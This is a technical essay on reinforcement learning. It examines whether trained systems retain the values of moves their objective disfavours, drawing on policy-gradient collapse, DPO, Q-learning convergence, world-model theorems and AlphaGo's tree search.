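The trap depends on the update rule as well as the reward. Mei and Osband keep the rewards and the softmax but shrink the updates from rare moves that score below average, and the policy escapes from the same bad start far sooner. Their proof of convergence covers policies with a separate logit for every move in every situation. They give a counterexample in which situations share weights and the method gets stuck. In a test with a small neural network, however, the method recovered from bad starts faster than the standard one.

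This argument concerns the probability of choosing C, which can be low even when the system's estimate of C's value is high. It bears on that estimate only indirectly, by showing that the system gathers less and less evidence about C. A critic with a separate entry for each move could record C's reward of 2 after a single try and keep that entry while the policy chose C less and less often.

### How a fixed difference in reward keeps pushing

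Moves can also become very rare even when their rewards are nearly as high as the favourite's. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn attribute this to the way common methods compute the advantage. They mainly criticise proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the average.

In their example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The two start out equally likely. The estimate of the average reward starts at 0 and is then set to the latest reward after each completion. The first "wedding" earns 1 more than the estimate, which raises its probability to 73%. A "party" then earns 0.5 less than the estimate, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%. A second "party" matches the new estimate and changes nothing.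 The next "wedding" earns 0.5 more than the estimate, and its probability rises to 88%. The probability of "wedding" can keep rising this way forever, even though the model has already seen both rewards and neither has changed.

One commenter objected that the oscillating estimate was an artefact of the learning rate, which the example sets as high as it will go. The commenter put the collapse down to exploration, because the system updates greedily on what it has seen so far. The softmax formula partly settles the disagreement. With the exact average in place of the jumpy estimate, the push on "wedding" is

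$$\pi(\text{wedding}) \times 0.5\,\pi(\text{party}),$$

which is always positive. So the policy approaches a single answer without any oscillation. It does so more and more slowly, and after $t$ updates of size 1, the probability of "party" is roughly $1/t$. The commenter was right that oscillation isn't needed for collapse, but more exploration wouldn't prevent it either, since both rewards are fully known here.

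Turner and Einhorn propose comparing each reward with a prediction for the particular move taken, which requires a critic that keeps a separate prediction for each move. The updates stop once the system predicts both rewards correctly, leaving the logit of "wedding" exactly 0.5 above that of "party" and probabilities of about 62% and 38%. The difference in reward can then be read from the policy. Under the usual update, the gap between the logits mostly reflects how long training lasted, so the policy loses the value of "party", although a critic may still have it.

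The evidence that the fix works is mixed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect, a very small language-model-style network trained with PPO immediately learned the best strategy, alternating. Under the new rule it kept a mixture of strategies, but the results varied across trials, and the network may have been drifting towards choosing at random. If so, it kept the alternatives only by failing to learn which was better, and did not preserve their values. Another commenter pointed out that designers sometimes want total collapse, for example to rule out a move that could injure a co-worker.

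When two answers earn exactly the same reward, the objective gives no reason to prefer either, but training can still abandon one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, study language models that earn 1 for an answer a checker accepts and 0 otherwise. The method they analyse samples a group of $K$ answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. For two correct answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, they derive

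$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] \propto K\,\big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big).$$

When two answers are both correct, training increases the lead of the more common one, and the wider the gap, the faster it grows. In a small simulation with three correct outputs that started with equal probabilities, chance differences in the first samples determined which one came to dominate. This is consistent with the narrowing of outputs that researchers have measured in language models.

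An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in a group of sixteen only 1.6% of the time. Recovering such an answer is unlikely within a normal run, but Lochab and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call the loss irreversible, because a softmax never reaches zero and a rare appearance would still raise the answer's logit. The drift stops when every answer in the group is correct, because each reward then equals the average and the update is zero.

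### When a representation merges situations

Another argument, this one about the network's internal representation, is that a system can stop making distinctions it has no use for. In reinforcement learning, a rule that groups situations together is usually called a *state abstraction*. Some state abstractions preserve the best move but lose the values of the others.

Suppose situations X and Y each offer three moves, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 in X and 1, 0 and 0.9 in Y. The first move is best in both, so an agent loses no reward by treating X and Y as the same. Now suppose X and Y occur equally often and someone bars the first move. An agent that distinguishes X from Y gets 0.9, but one that treats them as the same averages 0.45 whichever move it picks, because each remaining move gives 0.9 in one situation and 0 in the other. In the geometric terms used earlier, the second agent's difference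 $d$ between the points for X and Y is zero, so no later calculation can distinguish them.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought groupings of this kind into one scheme. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a decision problem with states, moves and rewards.) The same researchers restate the scheme in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. It has five levels, of which three matter here:

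| What the grouping must preserve | May it merge X and Y? |
|---|---|
| The value of every move under best play | No |
| The best move and its value | Yes |
| The best move only | Yes |

One of the two stricter levels preserves the rules of the problem and the other preserves the action values for every possible policy, so both also keep X and Y separate.

Walsh and colleagues give an example in which the lost information concerns only a bad move. In a small grid world, one action changes a "colour" variable and carries a larger penalty the higher the colour already is. This action is never worth taking. A grouping that preserves all action values must keep track of colour, because colour determines the bad move's penalty, but a grouping that preserves only the best move and its value can drop colour and still support optimal planning. This is a very clear case of the strong claim, because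 the objective rules out a move and an agent can forget exactly how bad that move is without losing any reward.

However, merging too many situations can damage learning. Walsh and colleagues report that when a grouping preserves only the best move, standard planning and Q-learning (which learns action values from experience) can produce a worse policy. Two situations that call for the same move may have very different prospects, and averaging them misleads the agent about the moves that lead there. In policy confounding, an agent's own habits make a bad grouping look reliable. An agent that learns by estimating values therefore has a reason to keep information about more than the best move, though not necessarily every value.

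The theory describes which situations can be merged without losing reward, but it doesn't establish which ones a neural network merges. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, looked for such mergers in trained policy networks. In some environments, situations with the same best move came to produce nearly the same activity in the last layer before the choice of move, which they call action collapse. It appeared in a grid world with twelve states and in a simplified car-racing game, but not in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Conditions in the grid world were unusually tidy, since the agent had explored every state, each move was best in equally many states, and the policy visited all states equally often.

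If the last layer represented X and Y identically, a probe there could not recover the second move's value. An earlier layer might still distinguish them, because the network received different inputs. This failure also differs from the neglect of C, because the network in the grid world explored fully and had the chance to learn about other moves. Its last layer dropped distinctions that it did not need to choose a move.

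Zhou and colleagues also show that fixing the final weights in a symmetrical arrangement makes complete collapse optimal even without the idealized conditions. Their proof assumes that training can set the last layer's activity freely for each situation, so it ignores how the rest of the network makes some patterns of activity easier or harder to produce. In their experiments, networks with the fixed layer often learned faster and earned more reward. So merging can help a network, at least when the only aim is to choose the best move in the training task.

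### Values without evidence behind them

A system that learns action values must also output a number for moves that are not in its training data. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains that, in contrast to policy training, a value network predicts the reward of every move, and the policy takes the move with the highest prediction. Such a network usually has one output per move, but training reduces the squared difference between prediction and reward only for the moves in the data.

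Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, study systems that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. They use the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that such systems give to moves missing from the data. If the values are stored in a table, an untried move keeps its initial value. If a neural network estimates them, the value of an untried move depends on similar moves in the data, and it can be arbitrarily wrong when there are too few of those.

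The error can spread to moves that the system has tried. Suppose a familiar move earns nothing immediately and leads to a position with two replies. One reply is in the data and is worth 1. The other is untried, and its entry happens to start at 5. If later rewards count for 0.9 of their size, the familiar move is worth 0.9 on the evidence available. Q-learning instead assumes the reply with the highest entry and calculates

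$$0 + 0.9 \times \max(1, 5) = 4.5.$$

The system now has a bad estimate for a move it knows well, because of a number with no evidence behind it.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The agent that didn't choose the actions did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon began to take actions the expert never took because its critic overrated them, and the critic's value estimates grew without limit.

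More training on the same data doesn't help. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that giving more weight to the recorded moves that the current policy favours can still leave poor estimates if the moves it favours most are absent from the data. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same point about reweighting, which can't reconstruct a missing result. Fujimoto and colleagues propose restricting the policy to moves similar to those in the data, which avoids the untried moves but doesn't improve the system's estimates of them.

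An agent that collects new experience would soon correct the entry of 5 by trying the reply, but it would not correct an entry of −5, just as it would not correct its low estimate of the queen sacrifice.

This is good evidence that systems can be badly wrong about untried moves, but it doesn't fit the strong claim well, because a system with a wrong estimate still has an estimate. The important question is whether similar positions supported that estimate at all.

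### The thin set of states a policy reaches

A more geometric result seems at first to support the strong claim directly. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, consider agents such as simulated robots, whose situation is a list of $d_s$ numbers and whose action is a list of $d_a$ numbers. They prove that, starting from a given state, the states a trained policy reaches within a short time lie close to a smooth surface of dimension at most

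$$2d_a + 1.$$

The bound doesn't depend on $d_s$. A simulated cheetah with six joints to control would stay near a surface of at most 13 dimensions, however many sensor readings describe its state.

The number is the sum of three terms. Each control can move the state in one direction, which gives $d_a$ directions. The way those directions change as the state moves adds at most $d_a$ more, and the motion without any control adds one.

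The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment is smooth and deterministic, time is continuous, and the controls act on the motion additively. The policy is a two-layer network, linearized in its weights, whose width approaches infinity. Training uses learning rates that shrink towards zero and the true gradients of the action values, which a real system would have to estimate. The result holds only over short stretches of motion, with a small error that grows with the cube of their length.

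Experiments give the bound some support in that setting. Tiwari and colleagues trained agents on four simulated robots, and the estimated dimension of the states they visited was below the bound in all four cases. They also built an artificial system with a single control and between three and ten state variables. A controller free to vary its signal over time could drive this system to any state, but the states reached under the neural policies they tested never had an estimated dimension above 3.

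Those last policies were random draws from a family of networks and had no reward training. The thin surface in that experiment came from the small number of controls and the restricted kind of policy, so it can't be evidence that an objective had removed anything from the network.

Even for trained agents, the theorem describes where the robot goes, not what its networks can represent. A policy network accepts any list of $d_s$ numbers as input, including one that describes a state the robot has never reached, and a critic would produce a value for that state. The theorem does imply that the agent's own experience contains little direct evidence about states away from the surface. The critic may therefore suffer extrapolation error there, and a researcher would have to test its estimates to find out.

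### The conditions each argument needs

C rises slowly because the system learns only from its own samples. If a few recorded games by other players included C, training on them could supply the missing reward straight away. Extrapolation error can occur even when a system learns from others' data, and in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments it was worst when the data came from another agent. It depends on whether the data include the move being evaluated or similar ones.

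The arguments about probability also assume that training has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Lochab and colleagues left this penalty out to isolate the effect of the reward. It would counteract the shift towards a single correct answer, but it would help less with a move like C that was already rare at the start, because staying close to the starting policy would keep it rare.

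Merging X and Y leaves reward unaffected only if the agent has one task. If a second task sometimes bars the first move, the agent loses reward by treating X and Y as the same, so training favors separating them again. Limited capacity makes merging more likely because keeping X and Y distinct takes up capacity that the network could use for something else. A large network may not need to free up capacity, although Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training can merge situations even when capacity isn't scarce. The attainable-states theorem can't rely on limited capacity, since it assumes a network of unlimited width.

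Training to convergence supports some of the arguments and weakens another. The probability of "party" keeps shrinking as training continues, and in the tidy grid world the merging became clear as the policy converged. But C overtakes A if exact updates continue for long enough, so that argument holds only if training stops early or C is so rare that the system never samples it.

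## Mathematical reasons why the value of other moves can survive

The usual method for training a language model on human preferences penalizes the model for moving away from its starting policy. The arguments about probability left out this penalty, which changes what happens to low-scoring answers.

### Reading rewards from a penalised policy

The charge is a *KL penalty*. For answers $y$ to a single prompt, it turns the objective into

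$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a copy of the model from before reward training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

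The best policy under this objective takes each reference probability, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales the results by a factor $Z$ so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves

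$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is a loss for every policy except $\pi^*$. The formula for the reward also runs the calculation backwards, from probabilities to rewards. For two answers to the same prompt, $\log Z$ cancels:

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right].$$

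The cancellation is useful because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is often infeasible to compute, according to *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025).

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and they earn rewards of 1 and 0.

| $\beta$ | Better answer | Worse answer | Log of the odds | Log of the odds times $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
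| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 20 | 1 |

In the last row, the probabilities still encode the full difference in reward, even though the worse answer appears only about twice in a billion samples. Anyone who judged the model by its output would conclude that the answer had gone. But a language model can compute the probability of any text it receives, so we can read the answer's probability without waiting for the model to produce it.

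*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases a training method, DPO, on this inversion. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and in a standard model of their choices, the probability of preferring $y_1$ depends only on $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$. If the difference is 1, that probability is 73%. DPO replaces the difference with the expression in probabilities above and adjusts the policy to predict the raters' choices, without training a separate reward model. Each update pushes up the probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the other, more strongly when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. Both answers come from a recorded dataset, so the model keeps receiving evidence about bad answers it would no longer produce. In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based training on the quality of summaries and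 single-turn dialogue.

For penalised moves, this is a real problem for the strong claim, but only limited information survives. Adding 5 to both rewards would produce the same policy, so nobody can tell from the probabilities whether both answers are good or both are bad, or use them to compare answers to different prompts. The calculation also needs the reference policy. Probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119 could equally come from a reference that already had those values and a reward that scored both answers the same. Recovering the information therefore requires comparing the model with its earlier version, and the trained model may have no access to that comparison.

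The recovered difference also reflects only the training reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the formula keeps their relative odds the same as under the reference model. Suppose a checker accepts both a clear proof and a muddled one, and the reference model produces the clear one four times as often. At the optimum, the ratio is still four to one. The penalty thus preserves the reference model's preferences between equally rewarded answers, but it doesn't add new ones.

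Real training also stops short of the optimum. With $\beta = 0.05$, suppose it ends when the worse answer has a probability of one in 10,000. The log of the odds is then about 9.2, which implies a difference in reward of 0.46 instead of 1. If the model learns from its own samples, the worse answer by then appears so rarely that it adds almost nothing to further training. An observer couldn't detect the error from the policy alone, since every policy is the exact optimum for *some* reward. The derivation also assumes that the probabilities for each prompt can take any values, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts.

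### Trying every move forever

Q-learning stores the value of each move directly. After making move $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the system updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The term in brackets is the target, which is the reward just received plus the best recorded value for the next situation, discounted by $\gamma$. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the target.

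Suppose a Q-learner at the maze junction takes the exit with the highest entry on 90% of its visits and chooses among all three at random on the rest. Once left has the highest entry, the system goes straight about once in thirty visits. Each try returns 0.8, so the entry for straight settles at 0.8. The system learns this value more slowly because straight is the worse exit, but the estimate isn't biased. What happens at one exit doesn't affect the entry for another, whereas in the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the failures of B could push down the probability of C.

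The maximum in the target matters when a move's value depends on later play. The system may follow a queen sacrifice with a random blunder, but the target uses the follow-up move with the highest recorded value, not the one the system played. As the entries for the follow-up moves improve, so does the entry for the sacrifice, even if early losses had lowered it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem that every entry converges to its true value with probability 1 if there are finitely many situations and moves, rewards are bounded and discounted, the system tries every move in every situation infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The true value is the return from making the move and playing perfectly afterwards, and the guarantee covers the worst moves as well as the best. According to *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021),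 Watkins outlined the first proof in 1989, and he and Dayan gave it in full in 1992.

The proof works because replacing every entry by its expected target multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a largest error of 1 becomes at most 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. But the system sees only one random outcome at a time, so the step sizes have to average out the noise. Their sum must be infinite so that an entry can move as far as needed to correct an error, and the sum of their squares must be finite so that the noise shrinks to zero. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th try meets both conditions.

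Occasional random moves don't guarantee that the system tries everything infinitely often. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that the system must also be able to reach every situation and not get trapped. If the maze had a pit with no way out, and the run never restarted, the system would visit the rest of the maze only finitely often, and the values there could stay wrong.

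Chess has far more positions than any program could visit once, let alone infinitely often, although traps are not a problem because games end. Programs therefore use a network instead of a table, which loses the theorem's guarantee and introduces the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues studied. So the theorem refutes the strong claim for small problems with thorough exploration, but it is much weaker evidence about a large system that stopped trying a move early.

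### What agents with many goals must know

A Q-table holds values for one reward. A system that represented where each move leads could work out values for many rewards. Such a representation is usually called a *world model*, and several recent theorems describe when an agent must have one.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. The goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let $P$ be the probability that a given move in a given state leads to a given next state. Then anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate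 $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the floor by one maze exit is slippery, and attempts to go through it succeed 70% of the time. A researcher sets the agent the goal of making ten attempts and *either* succeeding at most $k$ times *or* succeeding more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one side. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an ideal agent bets on "more than $k$" up to $k = 6$ and on "at most $k$" from $k = 7$. From this switch, the researcher can infer a success rate of about 0.7, although the agent never reported a number. For goals of depth 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error for this exit is below 0.07.

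This bears on excluded moves because the estimate covers every move in every state, including moves that are unwise under most goals. But the agent needs the information only because some goals require those moves. Going right at the junction earns no reward under the original objective, but an agent that might have to fetch something from the room on the right needs to know where that exit leads. The theorem doesn't show that an agent must know about moves that *all* its goals exclude.

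Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five moves. The error in the recovered model fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed some goals completely and so violated the theorem's assumption. But the agent's training data came from random moves, so it had evidence about every option. The experiment doesn't test an agent that learned mainly from the moves it preferred.

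The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal concerning only the next step, but whose policy is compatible with any value of a transition probability between 0 and 1, so the environment's probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Even for agents with longer goals, the estimate can have a large relative error when the outcome is rare, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a move opens a hidden door.

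An agent trained on one reward falls between these cases. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from one deterministic policy that is optimal there. If the observer starts with no preference among possible environments, the answer is exactly

$$n \log m$$

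for $n$ states and $m$ moves, whatever the reward, provided it isn't the same everywhere. For a maze with a thousand three-way junctions, that comes to about 1,585 bits, which is just enough to list the best exit at each junction. By how much the other exits fall short isn't in the list. This is a limit on what the choices reveal, and the network that makes them may contain more, as the value table did.

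The 2025 theorem also left open whether an agent that chooses randomly could do without a world model. Two later papers rule this out under suitable conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to random policies with a failure rate below one half, and to agents that can't see the whole state. It also proves a version that needs success on far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the test goals. If one bet wins three times in four and the opposite bet once in four, an agent within 5% of the best possible success rate can choose the worse bet at most 7.5% of the time, so its choices still indicate which bet is better.

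Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. He also shows that a recovered model can determine how often a move would succeed without determining whether it would have succeeded on a particular occasion. The distinction doesn't matter in chess, because a move always has the same immediate result. In a game with dice, someone who knows that a sacrifice wins 60% of the time still can't tell whether it would have won yesterday.

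Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that realistic agents satisfy the original premise. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals built around a particular transition must have accurate information about it, with an error that scales roughly as $1/n$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it is better suited to checking an agent in a known environment than to discovering facts about an unknown one. Their theory allows the agent to be badly wrong about any transition that hasn't passed the test. Such partial knowledge seems more plausible for a capable system than either complete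 knowledge or complete ignorance, and an excluded move could easily be among the transitions the agent is wrong about.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove an earlier theorem about agents that keep one goal while their environment changes. If an agent chooses well under a large enough range of changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the environment, which predicts the effects of interventions. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point of reward for carrying an umbrella and 4 for getting wet, so it should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 25%. A researcher can find the usual chance of rain by telling the agent that a machine will keep the sky dry on some fraction of days, and varying that fraction. If the agent stops carrying the umbrella when the fraction passes 50%, the usual chance of rain must be 50%, because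 half of that is 25%.

The theorem covers only decisions that leave the relevant parts of the environment unchanged, just as the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. It therefore doesn't apply directly to chess or mazes, where a move changes the situation. It also requires the agent to cope with a wide range of changes, so it doesn't guarantee anything about an agent that has only had to cope with one climate.

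Even a perfect world model doesn't supply values by itself. It might predict that going straight leads to a room with a piano, but whether this is better than a room with a window depends on what someone wants. Richens and Everitt's converse result, which derives good policies from models, starts from a given utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Richens and colleagues likewise describe planning as calculating from both a model and a goal. An agent with a good model and only its training reward can therefore work out what an excluded move would earn. To judge the move by an outside standard, it also needs that standard in a form that applies to the states its model distinguishes. Even then, reaching a judgment may take a lot of search.

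### One representation for every reward

A system can do most of that work in advance. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) describes a system that explores without any reward and stores a summary of what it finds. When someone later specifies a reward, the system computes action values for that reward without planning.

The method relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, action values are a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose going straight leads to a storeroom and then to a garden, where the trip ends, and each step into the future counts for 0.9 of the one before. The discounted number of visits is 0.9 for the storeroom and 0.81 for the garden. If only the garden pays 1, going straight is worth 0.81. If only the storeroom pays 1, it is worth 0.9. The visits are the same in both cases, and only the rewards that multiply them have changed. With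 the visits in a table $M^\pi$ and the rewards in a list $r$,

$$Q^\pi = M^\pi r.$$

The complication is that the visits depend on the policy, and the best policy depends on the reward. Touati and Ollivier deal with this by giving each policy a label $z$, a list of $d$ numbers. They train a *forward* function $F(s,a,z)$, which describes where a move leads under policy $z$, and a *backward* function $B(s,a)$, which describes how a situation is reachable. Training adjusts the two until their product $F^\top B$ matches the discounted visits, apart from a correction for how often each situation occurs in the data. For a new reward, the system computes

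$$z = \mathbb{E}[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)], \qquad Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

and takes the move with the highest $Q$. The resulting policy already picks the best move according to its own action values, which is the condition for being optimal. If the match is exact, the method gives the correct value of *every* move for *every* bounded reward. In a finite environment an exact match exists once $d$ is larger than the number of combinations of state and move, which for the thousand-junction maze means a little over 3,000.

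This constructed case refutes the strong claim as stated. An operator could fix $z$ so that the system always goes left at the junction and receives a reward of 1, like the table agents. The same weights would still contain the value of going straight under that reward, and under a different reward given only for going right. They could even contain the value of a position to a pupil, if someone could express that value as a score for states and moves.

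A defender of the claim could fairly reply that this system's training objective contains no reward and so never excluded anything. But that reply limits the claim to systems trained on a single reward. Q-learning with thorough exploration is such a system, and it learns the value of inferior moves as measured by that reward. The claim would therefore have to be limited further, either to evaluation by a standard other than that reward or to systems that explore too little.

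Touati and Ollivier tested the method on mazes, a simulated robot arm and the game Ms. Pac-Man, and it compared well with methods designed for reaching specified goals. About a hundred dimensions were enough for navigation. However, the system still needs a good way to explore, and with a small $d$ it tends to blur rewards that are close together. If a new reward is uncorrelated with everything in $B$, then $z$ is zero and every move scores zero. The system then can't evaluate moves by that reward, much as in the strong claim, but the cause is a lack of room in the representation, which no reward had shaped.

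### Whether policy-gradient learning needs value

Q-learners and forward-backward systems use values whenever they choose a move. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that *policy-gradient* systems, which learn by adjusting their policy directly, also rely on values, although they appear not to. Their paper addresses a dispute in neuroscience, where critics think the evidence that brains represent the value of actions is weaker than researchers once believed. Some of these critics recommend policy-gradient models of behaviour as a way to avoid assuming that brains represent these values.

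Fox and Loewenstein reply that such a learner doesn't need value for *acting* but does need it for *learning*. The exact direction of improvement for a policy with weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

which contains the action value. The simplest algorithms replace $Q$ with the reward that the system actually collected after the move, which is an estimate of $Q$ from a single sample. They can't use the immediate reward instead. A queen sacrifice brings an immediate reward of zero whether it wins or loses, so the update has to reflect the result of the game. In a *bandit* problem, where each choice brings a reward and nothing follows from it, value and expected reward are the same. Fox and Loewenstein suggest that the popularity of bandit tasks in behavioural experiments has helped to hide this point.

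Fox and Loewenstein call the values in a policy-gradient learner "volatile" because the learner computes an estimate, uses it for an update, and doesn't keep it for the next episode. Q-learning keeps its values and derives a policy from them when it has to act. Some policy-gradient methods don't represent value directly even during learning, because they keep a running record of the moves made and adjust it as rewards arrive. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge these methods but note that one can still calculate the value from what the methods store.

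Fox and Loewenstein's argument is convincing about learning, but it helps little with excluded moves. A volatile value exists only for a move that the system made, and a single game gives only a very rough estimate of that move's worth. These estimates are gone once training ends. Fox and Loewenstein count the whole learning algorithm as the agent, which makes sense for an animal that keeps learning, but a company usually releases a trained network without the update procedure. The single-entry table from the maze would contain only the word "left" even if it had been produced by policy-gradient training that used values at every step.

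Adding a critic preserves more information about the value of other moves, but the critic in PPO and similar methods usually estimates the value of a situation, not of each move available in it. Evaluating a move the system didn't make therefore requires a way to determine which situation would follow. In chess, the rules determine the next position, so a program can apply its critic to the position after any legal sacrifice, even if its policy gives that move a very small probability.

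## Game-playing programs and the moves they overlook or discover

A chess program can't explore every legal move in depth, so AlphaZero and similar programs use a *tree search* to choose which lines of play to examine. Such a program can miss a winning queen sacrifice because the search never examines that line or because the critic underestimates its value.

### How the search chooses what to examine

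For each position, the network produces a *prior*, which is the policy's probability for each legal move, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search then runs many short simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring move for each side in turn until it reaches a position the search has not seen. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

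The score that guides each simulation is

$$\hat Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}.$$

Here $\hat Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the move's prior, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to the move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits.

Suppose the sacrifice has a prior of 0.0001, $c$ is 1.5, and an untried move starts at a value of 0. The bonus is then $0.00015\sqrt{N}$. If the leading move stands at 0.5, and we ignore its own small bonus, the search first tries the sacrifice when

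$$\sqrt{N} = \frac{0.5}{0.00015} \approx 3{,}333,$$

which is after about 11 million visits. With a prior of 0.05, it takes only about 45. (The leader's bonus matters more in such a short search. If the leader had a prior of 0.9, counting its bonus would delay the first try to about 76 visits.)

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used 800 simulations per move to generate training games. Under the same assumptions as before, a move needs a prior of about 1.2% to get even one visit in a search of that length. They also added random noise to the priors before each training search to encourage exploration. If noise makes up a quarter of the mixed prior and there are thirty legal moves, this kind of noise lifts our sacrifice above 1.2% in roughly one search in five. The noise affects only the moves available in the current position, so it doesn't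 help with a sacrifice three moves ahead until the game reaches that point.

After the first visit, the critic's estimate matters more. If the critic values the position after the sacrifice at 0.9, the sacrifice immediately becomes the leading move. If the critic misses the follow-up and values the position at −0.5, the sacrifice falls one point behind the leading move, and its bonus has halved. The search then returns to it after about 700 visits if its prior is 0.05, but only after about 178 million if its prior is 0.0001.

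The search also changes what the policy learns. AlphaZero trains its policy to match each move's share of the visits, so if the sacrifice gets 600 of 800 visits, training pushes its probability towards 75%. This corrects the policy much faster than in the earlier example with moves A, B and C, where the policy learned only from moves it had played. However, a move with no visits has a target of zero, so every search that never visits the sacrifice lowers its probability a little.

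### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its most famous move was move 37 of the second game. Lee's was move 78 of the fourth, the only game he won. Google DeepMind puts the probability of each move being played at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo's policy first learned to predict human experts' moves, so its low prior for move 37 mostly reflected how rarely experts play such moves, and the reward had not necessarily counted against it.

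In the worked example, a move this improbable needed 11 million visits, but that number grows with the square of the leading move's advantage. If that advantage were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the search would try the improbable move after about 111,000 visits. AlphaGo's settings were different, so these figures only illustrate how a search can reach such a move when the game is close. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must then have had a very high action value to overcome its low prior. AlphaGo calculated this value partly from its value network and partly from quick simulated games played to the end.

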